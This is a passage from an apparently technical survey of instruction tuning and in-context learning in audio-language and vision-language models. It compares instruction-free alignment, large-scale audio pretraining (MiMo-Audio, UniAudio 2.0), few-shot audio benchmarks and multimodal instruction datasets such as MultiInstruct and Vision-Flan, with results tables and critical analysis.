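| Audio Flamingo 3 | 26.7 million | 72.4 | 58.5 | | 51.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | | 71.0 | 56.7 | 60.6 | 52.2 | 61.3 |
| Instruction-free, AudioSet encoder | 0.6 million | 66.3 | 54.3 | 47.0 | 52.8 | 62.9 |
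| Instruction-free, Whisper | 0.6 million | 64.6 | 52.3 | 50.6 | 48.4 | 72.6 |

The clearest advantage is in following instructions, as expected from a language model that has not been retrained. In other areas, the two versions are competitive with the strongest rivals but mostly score below them, and they do worst on speech. On MMAU's speech questions, the Whisper version scored 60.1, compared with 68.9 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The comparison covers rivals from 2023 to 2025, so it leaves out newer models such as Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus.

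AzeroS did better on speech. It averaged 77.3% on a speech test that includes gender, age and emotion, compared with 74.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 74.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shao and colleagues point out that this test mostly covers properties present in their training data. On VoiceBench, which depends almost entirely on the words spoken, AzeroS scored 73.1, while Whisper combined with the same language model scored 76.1.

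They list DeSTA2.5-Audio at 66.0 on VoiceBench, but Lu and colleagues report 74.5, which would put it ahead of AzeroS. Lu's team instructed the model in a system message to act as a voice assistant, which may account for some of the difference. DeSTA2.5-Audio also has an advantage on this kind of test because its language model receives a Whisper transcript along with the adapter's vectors.

### Encoder, language model and amount of data

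Zhou and colleagues next changed the encoder while keeping the language model and the training data fixed. The first three score columns are parts of MMAU, with fewer questions than in the previous table.

| Encoder | Originally trained for | Sounds | Music | Speech | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet-Zipformer | Naming 527 kinds of sound | 80.8 | 69.8 | 54.1 | 47.0 |
| Whisper-large-v2 | Transcription | 75.7 | 62.9 | 60.4 | 50.6 |
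| Qwen3-ASR | Transcription | 63.4 | 51.8 | 55.2 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Audio and language together | 67.9 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio and language together | 68.8 | 50.9 | 45.7 | 43.3 |

The best encoder for each subject was one trained on something close to it. They explain this with a bound:

performance ≤ min(I(E), C(L))

I(E) is the information that the encoder retains about the sound, and C(L) is the range of responses available to the language model. These have no common unit, so the formula expresses an idea but can't give a score. The idea is valid because a projector can't restore what the encoder has lost or teach a frozen model a new skill.

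But some of these scores are well below any such limit. The complete Qwen2.5-Omni model, whose language model also trained on audio, averaged 71.5 on the same MMAU questions. Its encoder averaged only 55.1 with the frozen language model, or 59.0 when the projector passed on twice as many vectors per second. The encoder must therefore retain more about the sound than the frozen model used. For Whisper, however, doubling the vectors lowered the average from 66.3 to 46.1.

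Replacing the language model made little difference if the new model also generated the replies. With the Qwen3-Omni encoder, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 61.2 on MMAU and the newer Qwen3-8B averaged 60.6. When Qwen3-8B was trained on Qwen2.5's replies, its average fell to 54.7. A developer who changes the language model therefore needs to regenerate all the replies, but not the captions. Lu and colleagues estimate that regenerating the replies for their 5 million examples takes less than a day on one graphics processor.

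More data helped only with some abilities. Increasing the training set from 577,000 to 4.18 million examples changed the MMAU average by no more than two points for any encoder. With the AudioSet encoder, the MMAR score rose from 54.3 to 58.1 and the score for open-ended answers rose from 50.8 to 67.5. With Whisper, accuracy on MMAU's speech questions fell from 60.4 to 52.6. Zhou and colleagues attribute this fall to dilution of the speech data, although they also say that added speech made up a fixed 10% of each training set. Their published totals instead imply about 180,000 added speech examples at every size, or 31% of the smallest set and 4% of the largest, which would make dilution a good explanation.

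### Does an equal reply without a question guarantee equal replies with one?

The case for leaving out instructions rests on a claim about the frozen language model. Let h be the vectors for a recording, c its caption and i an instruction. Zhou and colleagues call h and c aligned under i if the model gives every possible reply the same probability in both cases:

p(· | h, i) = p(· | c, i)

They then claim that alignment with no instruction implies alignment under every instruction. If this were true, training on unprompted replies would be enough for any question a user might ask.

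An example in *AzeroS* shows that a text model can leave out details about the speaker when it isn't asked for them. A speaker says in Chinese that her region has a famous tourist city, Xiamen, and the Wuyi Mountains, which she has not visited. The description adds that she is a young woman. Without an instruction, the text model replied with travel advice and mentioned neither her age nor her gender. When asked to describe everything it could hear, it included both.

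Suppose a projector discards age, so that this speaker and a woman of eighty produce the same vectors. If the unprompted reply is travel advice for both, the projector still fits the target perfectly. But when a user asks how old the speaker is, the text model can answer from the description, while the vectors give the audio model no information about age. This contradicts the claim, because the two models' replies can differ once there is an instruction even though they matched without one.

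One can object that this example shows only one reply, while the claim requires the probability of every possible reply to stay the same when the property changes. A language model told that the speaker is eighty might sometimes recommend a cable car. If every property causes such differences, perfect alignment would preserve them all. In practice, training stops well short of perfection, and rare mentions hardly affect the loss.

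A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how little the training loss penalises a projector for discarding the speaker's age. Suppose one reply in a hundred reveals whether the speaker is young or old, and a projector that discards age gets this right half the time. This adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss on each such reply, which averages about 0.007 over all replies. At AudioChatLlama's average loss of about 0.35 per token, a 300-token reply has a total loss of about 105. Discarding age would therefore raise the loss by less than 0.01%.

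So the claim also requires that any two inputs that produce the same unprompted reply produce the same reply under every other instruction. Shao and colleagues state a practical version, which they call "self-elicit capability", meaning that the language model must mention everything in the description without being asked. If it doesn't, they recommend going back to an instruction such as "Describe all the information you can hear." Zhou and colleagues don't attach this condition to their claim, but they say elsewhere that the method's success depends on varied recordings and rich replies.

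Shao and colleagues tested what happens when the condition fails. They told the text model to write short, natural conversational replies, which mention the speaker's characteristics less often. A projector trained on these replies became worse at recognising age. Its accuracy on spoken science questions also fell, from 70.3% to 65.3%, so it had lost some detail about the words too. Adding the text model's replies to the "describe everything" instruction to the training data raised accuracy to 67.7%, recovering about half of the loss.

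BLSP provides similar evidence about wording, showing that matching the text model on one kind of reply isn't enough to match it on others. A continuation depends on a sentence's meaning and seldom on its exact words. After training on continuations alone, the model got 10.4% of the words wrong when asked to repeat clear English recordings, compared with 5.6% for the text model when it repeated the correct transcripts. Wang and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the continuations with plain repetition, and the error rate dropped to 6.4%. Accuracy also rose from 60.9% to 77.5% on a test of spoken commands, which repetition doesn't directly teach.

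Other results suggest that a model that gives long replies comes close to meeting the condition. Despite examples like the travel advice, training on unprompted replies made AzeroS better at recognising gender (83% accuracy against 75%) and age (64% against 57%) than training on replies to "Describe all the information you can hear." Across thousands of hours, enough of the unprompted replies must have mentioned these properties. But this depends on which language model is used, and a newer one that gives shorter answers might mention them less often.

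### What captions and encoders leave out

Even with perfect alignment, the audio model would be only as good as its captions. The loss doesn't require the projector to keep details that the captions omit, although Zhou and colleagues argue that long, detailed replies force it to keep nearly everything the encoder provides. If a caption omits the speaker's accent, the reply can't depend on the accent except by chance, so keeping it barely reduces the loss. Perfect alignment with that caption would even make the audio model unable to identify the accent, because the text model couldn't identify it from the caption.

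Long replies can also contain details that aren't in the sound. For a caption that mentions a woman's voice, clattering and crinkling, the language model's reply suggests that someone may be washing dishes or reading a newspaper. The projector can't learn to detect details that are missing from the audio, but it does learn to prompt the same speculation. A user who asks what is happening may then get a confident guess.

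The captions don't all have to be detailed. Zhou and colleagues compared captions from public datasets with longer ones from a model that describes recordings. The public captions gave better MMAU averages with all four encoders tested, though by only one point with the Qwen3-Omni encoder. But with that encoder, the longer captions improved the scores on speech, from 45.8 to 50.4 on MMSU. Speech seems to need more detailed captions than sounds such as a passing train.

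Better captions can't restore a property that the encoder has discarded, so Shao and colleagues added an encoder for voices to the one for words. DeSTA2.5-Audio, which uses only Whisper as its encoder, did worse than a transcript-based system on tasks about hearing disorders, speech sounds and the rhythm of speech. Lu and colleagues think their training data had too few examples of these properties, though Whisper may also have lost some of the detail.

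The systems also answer only in text, so they can't do tasks such as cleaning up a noisy recording. Shao and colleagues suggest attaching a speech synthesiser, but this would only let the model speak its answers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that text can't express every nuance of sound and propose training on pairs of recordings as a next step.

### From listing tasks to describing sounds

Some of the work saved by not listing tasks now goes into describing sounds. AzeroS needed no emotion recognition task, but it needed recordings with emotion labels. Only 68 of the 3,548 hours in its second stage have them, and these come mostly from the same sort of small, purpose-made datasets that supply the usual emotion tasks. Before the second stage, the system was poor at recognising gender and age, although its language model could interpret both words correctly.

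Much of the training on labelled audio also took place before the encoders were frozen. The voice encoder in AzeroS had trained on 8,000 hours of speech labelled for speaker identity, age, gender and emotion. The best encoder for sounds had learned 527 categories from AudioSet's labels. The projector's small training set is therefore a poor measure of how much labelled audio the whole system required.

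Still, describing the data takes less work than building a dataset for every task. A dataset of emotion labels answers one question, while a caption that mentions the emotion can support any question about it that the language model can handle. The work then grows with the number of properties to describe, not the number of questions people might ask about them. Software can also write many of the captions. The collection that Zhou and colleagues drew on has about ten million, of which people wrote or labelled fewer than 200,000. Language models produced most of the rest using other audio models, website descriptions or video. Errors and gaps in those sources carry over into the captions.

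Developers can also replace recordings with text, but only for tasks that depend solely on the words spoken. In *TASU*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a projector on text alone. Their encoder outputs a probability for each possible token at each moment, so they could imitate its output from a transcript by blurring the probabilities and randomly dropping or repeating tokens. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model got 6.5% of words wrong when transcribing clear English speech, compared with 3.3% for a similar model trained on 1,800 hours of audio. On the MMSU benchmark it scored slightly higher than that model, at 40.3% against 36.7%.

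Task lists are also still useful for fixing specific weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues trained their finished projector further on 234 hours of speech with ordinary questions and answers. Accuracy at matching speakers to their roles in a conversation rose from 56% to 93%, and the average score for speech rose by five points. The average scores for sounds and music each fell by more than four points. The language model stayed frozen, so a projector can evidently over-fit to a set of tasks too.

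## Learning audio tasks from large amounts of recorded sound

An audio model trained to match a text model's replies can learn only what a description in words conveys. Another approach is to train on the sound itself. GPT-3 learned to predict ordinary text and could then pick up tasks from examples in its prompt. If the same works for sound, a model that has learned to predict enough speech might convert one voice into another after a few example pairs, without a labelled dataset for voice conversion. *MiMo-Audio* tests this idea with over 100 million hours of recordings. Its developers estimate that this is about ten times more than any earlier open speech model used.

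### How sound becomes tokens

A recording is a long list of measurements, 24,000 per second for MiMo-Audio, but a language model needs a much shorter sequence of tokens. A tokeniser first encodes the sound as vectors, 25 per second for MiMo-Audio. It then replaces each vector with the closest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook, and uses that entry's number as the token.

One codebook gives a crude approximation, so most tokenisers apply several in turn, each to the error left by the one before. Suppose a value is 7.3 and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The closest entry is 5, which leaves an error of 2.3. If the second codebook contains −2, 0 and 2, the closest entry is 2, so the two tokens together represent 7. MiMo-Audio uses eight codebooks, two with 1,024 entries and six with 128. Each vector takes 10 + 10 + 6 × 7 = 62 bits, which comes to 1,550 bits per second of sound.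 The original recording, at 16 bits per measurement, takes about 250 times as many bits, although the developers describe the encoding as lossless.

Some tokenisers produce "semantic" tokens, which keep mainly the words. These tokens often come from speech recognition encoders and are easy to relate to text. Other tokenisers produce "acoustic" tokens, designed for rebuilding the recording. *MiMo-Audio* compares the voice in rebuilt English recordings with the original on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Its own tokeniser scored 0.85, while the one from GLM-4-Voice, an earlier speech model, scored 0.12 with about a ninth as many bits. If two speakers produce nearly the same tokens for a sentence, a model can't learn to turn one voice into the other, however many examples it is trained on.

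Keeping the voice is not enough, though. In *UniAudio 2.0*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the output of different tokenisers. Their own tokeniser produces "reasoning" tokens, trained to support text descriptions of the sound, and "reconstruction" tokens for rebuilding it.

| Input to the language model | Words wrong in transcription | Emotion, accuracy | Sound classification, accuracy |
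|---|---|---|---|
| DAC, acoustic tokens | 93.2% | 5.2% | 19.0% |
| Reasoning tokens only | 10.1% | 50.2% | 33.0% |
| Reconstruction tokens only | 16.3% | 42.1% | 48.7% |
| Both | 9.0% | 56.4% | 63.3% |
| Whisper's vectors, without tokens | 8.5% | 59.2% | 54.3% |

DAC preserves voices well, with a similarity of 0.91, but the language model could make almost no use of its tokens. MiMo-Audio addresses this with a tokeniser trained on 11 million hours of audio both to rebuild the sound and to help a language model predict matching text.

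### What MiMo-Audio learned from 100 million hours

MiMo-Audio starts from a text model with 7 billion parameters. It groups the sound vectors in fours, so the language model processes 6.25 positions per second of audio. In the first stage of pretraining, the model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of text and speech but learned to predict only the text. In the second, it trained on 5 trillion tokens and learned to predict sound as well. The 2.4 trillion audio tokens in that stage amount to about 107 million hours.

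Besides raw sound, the training used transcripts of the recordings made by software and descriptions of voices, emotions and backgrounds made by a captioning model. The second stage mixed speech continuation with transcription, text-to-speech, sound description and speaking in a described style. Pretraining therefore included several tasks that other developers use for instruction tuning.

The developers tracked the model's scores on four tests during training. Two tests had the model answer exam questions aloud after five examples, and the other two were voice conversion and speech-to-speech translation, each with 16 examples. Scores stayed near zero until the model had trained on about 0.7 trillion tokens, then rose steeply and levelled off. *MiMo-Audio* calls this a "GPT-3 moment" for speech.

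A simpler explanation for at least part of the jump may be that the model had become able to speak intelligibly. All four tests require spoken output, and the part of the network that generates speech had no training in the first stage. Intelligible speech would raise all four scores together, whether or not the model had become better at learning from examples.

The 16-example tests work as follows.

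| Task | Each example pair | New input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice conversion | One sentence spoken by A, then by B | A new sentence from A | The same sentence in B's voice |
| Translation | An English sentence and its Chinese translation, with varying speakers | A new English sentence | Its Chinese translation |
| Emotion conversion | One sentence from one speaker in two emotions | A new sentence in the first emotion | The same sentence in the second |
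| Speaking rate | One sentence at two speeds | A new sentence at the first speed | The same sentence at the second |
| Denoising | A noisy recording and its clean version | A new noisy recording | Its clean version |

The developers report scores for voice conversion and translation. For the other three tasks, which are harder to score automatically, they provide sample recordings. These show that the model can do each task, but not how often it succeeds.

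MiMo-Audio's knowledge carried over well from text to speech. On 8,549 exam questions, it scored 72.5 when the questions and answers were both text and 69.1 when both were spoken. Step-Audio2-mini, another open model, fell from 74.1 to 51.8. On MMAU, MiMo-Audio scored 66.0 with five examples. Instruction-free alignment did about as well with far less audio, but only for answers in text. Pretraining at this scale therefore has the clearest advantage on tasks with spoken output. Even there, its developers found that MiMo-Audio did poorly at generating speech with background music and at handling complex sound events.

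### The instruction tuning that followed

Xiaomi still instruction-tuned the model on 100 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the number used in pretraining. The mixture covered transcription, text-to-speech, questions about audio, spoken dialogue, speaking in a described style, and text dialogue. For the spoken dialogues, Xiaomi trained a separate speech synthesiser on more than 7 million hours of audio.

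This stage made the model usable as an assistant that could answer requests without a set of examples. Its MMAU score rose from 66.0 to 74.9, but the tuning data included questions about audio, so the gain did not come purely from following instructions better. On a Chinese test of speaking in a described style, the tuned model scored 70.5, compared with 51.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-tts. The tuned model still mispronounced formulas and did not always follow its system prompt. Training it to reason step by step before answering helped with speech but lowered its scores on sounds and music, because it made up details while reasoning.

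MiMo-Audio's pretraining may reduce the number of labelled tasks needed for instruction tuning, but Xiaomi did not test this by varying the tuning mixture.

### UniAudio 2.0 and tasks meant to be new

UniAudio 2.0 is built on a text model with 3 billion parameters. Its 60 billion audio tokens, at 17.5 per second, come to about 950,000 hours, including repeats. That is less than 1% of MiMo-Audio's total. Yang and colleagues tested both models with one and two examples, because UniAudio 2.0 can take in only 2,048 tokens at once.

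| Test | MiMo-Audio, one example | MiMo-Audio, two | UniAudio 2.0, one example | UniAudio 2.0, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, words wrong | 65.3% | 29.3% | 14.1% | 14.8% |
| Voice conversion, words wrong | 21.0% | 14.1% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| Voice conversion, similarity to target voice | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| English emotions, accuracy | 42.5% | 53.6% | 67.0% | 70.2% |
| Sound classification, accuracy | 45.3% | 76.0% | 59.8% | 62.8% |

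UniAudio 2.0 was clearly better than MiMo-Audio at denoising and emotion. But a second example improved all of MiMo-Audio's results and hardly changed UniAudio 2.0's, probably because the first example was enough for UniAudio 2.0 to identify a task from its training.

UniAudio 2.0's training data makes this more likely. The last training stage included sequences made of two recordings and their mixture, in varying order. A mixture followed by one of its clean parts closely resembles the denoising test. Other sequences repeated a sentence with a different pitch, speed or emotion, which is similar to voice conversion. The tokeniser had also trained on TUT Acoustic Scenes 2017, the dataset behind the sound classification test. When Yang and colleagues left out the last stage, the model did poorly on the few-shot and zero-shot tests. Their results are good evidence for training on many kinds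 of constructed sequence, which is closer to multitask training than to predicting more sound.

The UniAudio 2.0 paper also reports five zero-shot tests on tasks that had no training data of their own. The most striking result is on dysarthric speech, which is slurred because of poor muscle control. UniAudio 2.0 got 19.4% of the words wrong, compared with 80.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The speakers were unfamiliar, but the task was still transcription, which the model had been trained on extensively, so it would not count as unseen by FLAN's standard.

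A more novel test combined two trained skills by requiring the model to speak in the voice of a sample recording and in a style described in words. It matched the voice well, with a similarity of 0.89, but produced the right style only 32.6% of the time. In spoken conversation, it scored lower than LLaMA-Omni, a dedicated speech assistant, both for answers in text (3.66 against 3.99) and for answers in speech (2.16 against 3.47).

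### How to tell whether a task was absent

MiMo-Audio's developers say that voice conversion, style transfer and speech editing were absent from its training data. None of the seven training formats is a voice conversion task, but the recordings may still contain examples. Podcasts and broadcasts include interpreters repeating a speaker in another language, comedians redoing a line in someone else's voice, and sound engineers playing a clip before and after cleaning it. If such passages make up one millionth of the 100 million hours of recordings, the model trained on 100 hours of them, compared with five hours in SALMONN's whole emotion dataset.

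Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, searched the training data of a speech model trained at Apple for leaked test material, much as Wei and colleagues had searched FLAN's pretraining text. They looked in the text used to generate their synthetic speech for runs of 6 to 13 tokens that also occurred in three tests of spoken questions. Up to 7.7% of a test's questions had a match, though some matches were false alarms. The overlap had a small and mostly not statistically significant effect on scores.

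That method can find a copied question but not a task, because a task is a relation between two stretches of sound. For example, an interpreter's sentence shares no words with the original. A developer could instead search the transcripts for neighbouring passages that have the same meaning in two languages, or the same words from two speakers. Examples of denoising would be harder to find this way. Even after finding every match, the developer would have to train another model without them to measure how much they had contributed.

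Voice conversion also combines skills that MiMo-Audio had learned in training, which were transcribing speech, producing speech from text and continuing a recording in the same voice. Converting voices in response to example pairs is a real achievement, but the model generalised to a new combination of these skills rather than to a wholly unfamiliar task.

### Recognising a task or learning a rule

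A more practical approach is to design tests whose answers could not have been in any training data. *AudioICL-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates task recognition, in which examples prompt a model to do something it can already do, from task learning, in which the model has to work out a new rule. In one task, each question consists of a spoken digit, a drum sound and another digit. The drum sound stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and its meaning changes from one set of examples to the next, so a model can only guess without the current examples.

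They tested five models on 300 prompts per task. The table shows accuracy on seven of the nine tasks for Qwen3-Omni, which did best overall, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

| Task | Guessing | Qwen3-Omni, no examples | Qwen3-Omni, five | Gemini 3 Flash, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with one drum sound | 33.3% | 34.0% | 98.7% | 77.7% |
| Arithmetic with two drum sounds | 11.1% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
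| Naming three sounds in order, using labelled samples | 12.5% | 56.0% | 89.0% | 10.3% |
| Counting drum sounds | 12.5% | 0.3% | 68.3% | 36.0% |
| Giving the length of a noise in seconds | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Decoding Morse code, with a key | near 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Detecting a faulty machine | 50.0% | 49.7% | 55.3% | 51.0% |

The first row is the best evidence that an audio-language model can learn a new rule from examples. Counting is weaker evidence, because the rule is the same in every prompt and the model may use the examples only to recognise that it should count. Qwen3-Omni's counting score fell from 68.3% to 5.0% without the general instruction to look for a pattern.

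The failures have at least two causes. When Chen and colleagues reduced the Morse task to a single letter, Qwen3-Omni got 11.5% right, compared with 3.8% for guessing, so it could barely tell short beeps from long ones. In the task with two drum sounds, the model could hear the sounds and had learned single rules almost perfectly, but it failed to learn two rules at once and apply them in sequence.

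In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave six models between one and eight examples of transcription, emotion recognition, gender recognition and general questions about audio. At first, every example stated the task and a required format, such as capital letters. The researchers then removed the format requirement, and finally the task description, leaving only recordings and answers. They left the general questions out of this last step because those questions make no sense without their text.

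Examples mainly taught the models the answer format. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal followed the format in 53% of cases without examples and 98% with one. It still followed it in 97% of cases when the task description was removed and it had only example recordings and their answers. Adding more examples improved performance on the tasks themselves little or not at all, and most models did worse without the task description.

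Piao and colleagues ran two further experiments using only recordings and answers. In the first, they shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched the recordings. Transcription got worse, but emotion recognition stayed about the same in both models they tested. In the second, they blocked the models from using either the recordings or the answers in the examples. Blocking the answers reduced accuracy on emotion and gender almost to zero, while blocking the recordings usually lowered it less. They conclude that the models use examples mostly to determine which answers are allowed. The blocking result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because blocking the answers also removes the information about whether to reply "sad" or write a transcript.

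Both studies tested Qwen2.5-Omni, which scored 83.7% on arithmetic with one drum sound. It can therefore connect sounds with answers when there is no other way to solve the problem. In Piao and colleagues' tests, it could already recognise emotions, so correct pairings helped little. Neither study included MiMo-Audio, so it remains unclear whether 100 million hours of pretraining makes a model better at learning new rules from sound.

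### The same rules in other kinds of data

Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, asked whether this kind of ability is unique to language. They wrote 100 rules for changing an eight-digit string of ones and zeros, such as reversing it, and translated the strings into the units each model works with. For a protein model, a one might be one amino acid and a zero another. For a model that forecasts time series, the ones and zeros were upward and downward bumps in a curve. As a control, they shuffled the outputs among the examples.

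| Training data of the model | Correct pairs | Shuffled pairs | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer sequences | 48.1% | 16.7% | 31.4 |
| Images | 43.5% | 18.3% | 25.2 |
| Time series | 32.6% | 14.0% | 18.5 |
| Genomes | 33.2% | 15.2% | 18.0 |
| Language | 30.0% | 16.1% | 13.9 |
| Proteins | 26.4% | 16.5% | 9.9 |
| Piano music | 17.3% | 16.3% | 1.1 |

A chess model showed no benefit from correct pairs, so not every kind of structured data is enough, although Breslow and colleagues point out that a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. Next-token prediction can still produce this ability without human language, which makes the premise behind MiMo-Audio more plausible. The music result is weak evidence about recorded sound because the model trained on notes rather than recordings, had only 50 million parameters and processed one billion tokens.

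### What pretraining costs, and who can pay

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six operations per parameter per token. For Xiaomi's 7 billion parameters and 7.6 trillion tokens, that is about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a reasonable assumption for one Nvidia H100 processor, training would take about 220,000 processor-hours and cost about $440,000 at $2 an hour. This excludes the cost of the tokeniser, transcribing the recordings, failed runs and salaries.

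At $20 an hour, the same money would buy 22,000 hours of labelling, enough for about twelve datasets like the emotion dataset estimated earlier, which needed 1,800 hours of listening. If pretraining teaches a model even a few dozen usable tasks, it is cheaper than labelling a dataset for each one.

The recordings are harder to obtain than the processors. Udandarao and colleagues at Apple started with more than 10 million hours of audio from the web, then had to separate speakers, filter by language, transcribe everything and discard bad transcripts. Most of the resulting data came from podcasts, interviews and talk shows, so it was heavy on entertainment, sport and religion and light on science and finance. Collecting more of the same recordings would not have filled those gaps. They got their largest gain by making a third of the speech data synthetic questions and answers, which raised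 the average score on three tests of spoken questions from 40.7% to 47.9%.

Universities can train audio models at a smaller scale. Yang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, trained UniAudio 2.0 on 64 H100 GPUs, using mostly public datasets. Xiaomi has released MiMo-Audio's weights, so other groups can try new tasks on it without training a model themselves, although they can't search its training recordings.

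A factory that wants to detect faults in one type of machine could never record millions of hours of them, but it can label a few hundred recordings. The easiest way to use these would be as examples in a prompt. However, the best model in AudioICL-Bench reached only 55.3% on this task with five examples, so for now the factory would probably still have to train a model on its labels.

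## Images, animal sounds and robot control

Developers have also tried FLAN's method on images, animal sounds and robots. Researchers have published many labelled image datasets, but animal recordings usually come with a species name and little else, and each robot example requires a physical demonstration. Comparing the three fields helps show what the method depends on, although their tests of "unseen" tasks vary too much in strictness to compare scores directly.

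### From 62 image tasks to 187

*MultiInstruct* (Xu, Shen and Huang, 2022) is the first instruction-tuning collection for images and text. It contains 34 tasks from earlier research, such as answering questions about a picture, and 28 more derived from the same labels. For example, a dataset that pairs regions of a picture with captions also yields a task in which the model picks the right caption from several. The 62 tasks draw on 21 public datasets and fall into ten groups. Two experts wrote five instructions for each task and checked each other's wording.

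The researchers tuned OFA, a model pretrained on images and text, and tested it on nine tasks left out of its pretraining and tuning. As in FLAN, they also trained a version with task names in place of instructions. Scores for the untuned model and the instruction-tuned one are averages over five instructions.

| Unseen task | OFA, untuned | Tuned with task names | Tuned with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
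| Answering by pointing to a region | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.2 |
| Extracting text from a picture | 17.6 | 36.3 | 62.4 |
| Answering questions about text in a picture | 9.3 | 23.8 | 26.5 |
| Continuing a dialogue about a picture | 28.7 | 25.2 | 32.9 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.4 | 29.0 | 31.2 |
| Naming the type of disaster | 9.6 | 62.7 | 56.0 |
| Deciding whether a picture supports a statement | 41.9 | 55.7 | 55.1 |
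| Judging statements about position, true or false | 35.3 | 53.8 | 53.9 |
| Judging other statements, true or false | 52.1 | 55.4 | 56.2 |

The second to fourth rows are ROUGE-L scores and the others are percentages of correct answers.

Tuning with instructions improved all nine scores, but some of the gain came from learning the form of the answer. Untuned OFA scored 35% on a true-or-false task where guessing gives about 50%, so many of its outputs were probably neither "true" nor "false". After tuning, it did only slightly better than guessing on both true-or-false tasks. Xu and colleagues report that instructions worked better than task names on every task, which is true for the best of the five instructions. On the average of all five, task names did better on the disaster task and slightly better on the supported-statement task.

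Adding groups of training tasks raised the average score on unseen tasks and made the model less sensitive to wording. But text tasks could not replace image tasks. When the researchers tuned OFA on 832 text tasks alone, its score on supported statements fell from 41.9 to 14.9. They found that this model attended much less to the picture.

*Vision-Flan* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) extended the list to 187 tasks with 1.66 million examples. Two doctoral students searched for datasets, and seven graduate students prepared them and wrote instructions. When the team derived a new task from existing labels, they solved 20 examples by hand and kept the task only if their answers matched the targets.

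The researchers also varied the number of tasks while keeping the total number of examples roughly constant. MMBench and MMMU are mostly multiple-choice, MME uses yes-or-no questions, and POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture.

| Training examples | Tasks | MMBench | MME | POPE | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 58.3 | 723.9 | 81.0 | 32.6 |
| 100,000 | 187 | 58.8 | 1,314.3 | 83.3 | 33.3 |
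| 200,000 | 20 | 58.8 | 897.3 | 83.4 | 31.8 |
| 200,000 | 187 | 63.5 | 1,373.5 | 83.6 | 33.7 |

On MME, training on 187 tasks with 100,000 examples gave a much better result than training on 20 tasks with twice as many examples. The other three scores rose by 0.2 to 4.7 points. The MME score may have risen most because a model trained on ten tasks had little practice with the kind of question MME uses. These benchmarks don't exclude task types that occurred in training, so they are weaker evidence of generalisation than the nine tests in MultiInstruct.

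### What model-written data added

Answers in research datasets are often a word or two long, and the model trained on Vision-Flan learned to answer that way. It scored only 38.5 on LLaVA-Bench, which measures how well answers match people's preferences. Xu and colleagues then trained it on 1,000 examples that GPT-4 had written from captions and other text labels. Its LLaVA-Bench score rose to 78.3, while its MME score fell from 1,537.8 to 1,490.6. Using more than 1,000 of these examples lowered the LLaVA-Bench score and made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about absent objects.

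Mixing the two kinds of data from the start worked less well.

| Training | GPT-4 examples | MME | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed together | 1,000 | 1,364.0 | 52.7 |
| Mixed together | 158,000 | 1,317.9 | 63.9 |
| Human-labelled tasks first, then GPT-4 data | 1,000 | 1,490.6 | 78.3 |

GPT-4's examples make up less than 0.1% of the mixture in the first row, so it isn't surprising that they changed the style less. But they make up about 9% in the second row, and the model still did worse than with two stages.

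Xu and colleagues conclude that the GPT-4 data changes how a model answers but adds little ability, much as LIMA's small training set taught mainly style. That data covered only three kinds of task, though, so the experiment can't rule out that a broader machine-written set would add more ability.

### Describing the change from input to output

The tasks in MultiInstruct and Vision-Flan nearly always require an answer in text. Many other vision tasks turn one picture into another, and researchers usually call them by technical names such as "semantic segmentation". Shen, Wei and colleagues (*Explanatory Instructions*, 2024) think these names hold back generalisation because a model can treat them as arbitrary labels, for which "Task X" would work just as well.

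They assembled about 12 million examples in which the instruction describes how the output should differ from the input. One example pairs a photograph of a mooncake with a drawing of its outlines, and the instruction is to strip away colour and texture and keep only the prominent outlines. A second instruction describes the reverse change, so each pair of pictures supplies two examples.

The researchers used these to tune a 7-billion-parameter version of Lumina-mGPT, which handles pictures and text as tokens. The table shows FID scores, which measure how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones, so lower scores are better.

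| Task counted as unseen | Lumina-mGPT | Tuned on descriptions | A model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a missing area | 42.7 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Extending a picture beyond its edges | 42.7 | 15.2 | 7.8 |
| Turning an outline into a picture | 61.7 | 26.9 | 14.7 |

The tuned model came much closer to the specialists, but the third task was not really new. The test used outlines from one edge-detection method, and the training data included turning outlines from another method into pictures. Under FLAN's rule, the two tasks would have been in the same cluster. Shen and colleagues also trained a version without both outline tasks, and their sample pictures show that it could still follow such requests. The comparison with Lumina-mGPT can't separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the extra training.

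The model failed at the reverse tasks of drawing a picture's outlines or making a depth map, in which brightness represents distance. Shen and colleagues suspect that pretraining is the reason. The original model had learned from captioned pictures what "sky" looks like, so it could fill in an outline of a landscape. But if it had never learned to produce anything like a depth map, a description in words would not be enough for it to make one.

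### Why captions from the web help

Pictures on web pages often have text next to them that describes what they show. Developers can collect very large numbers of these pairs without paying anyone to label them. Vision-Flan's image encoder, CLIP, learned to match pictures with captions, and Vision-Flan's projector was then trained on another large set of captioned pictures before instruction tuning began.

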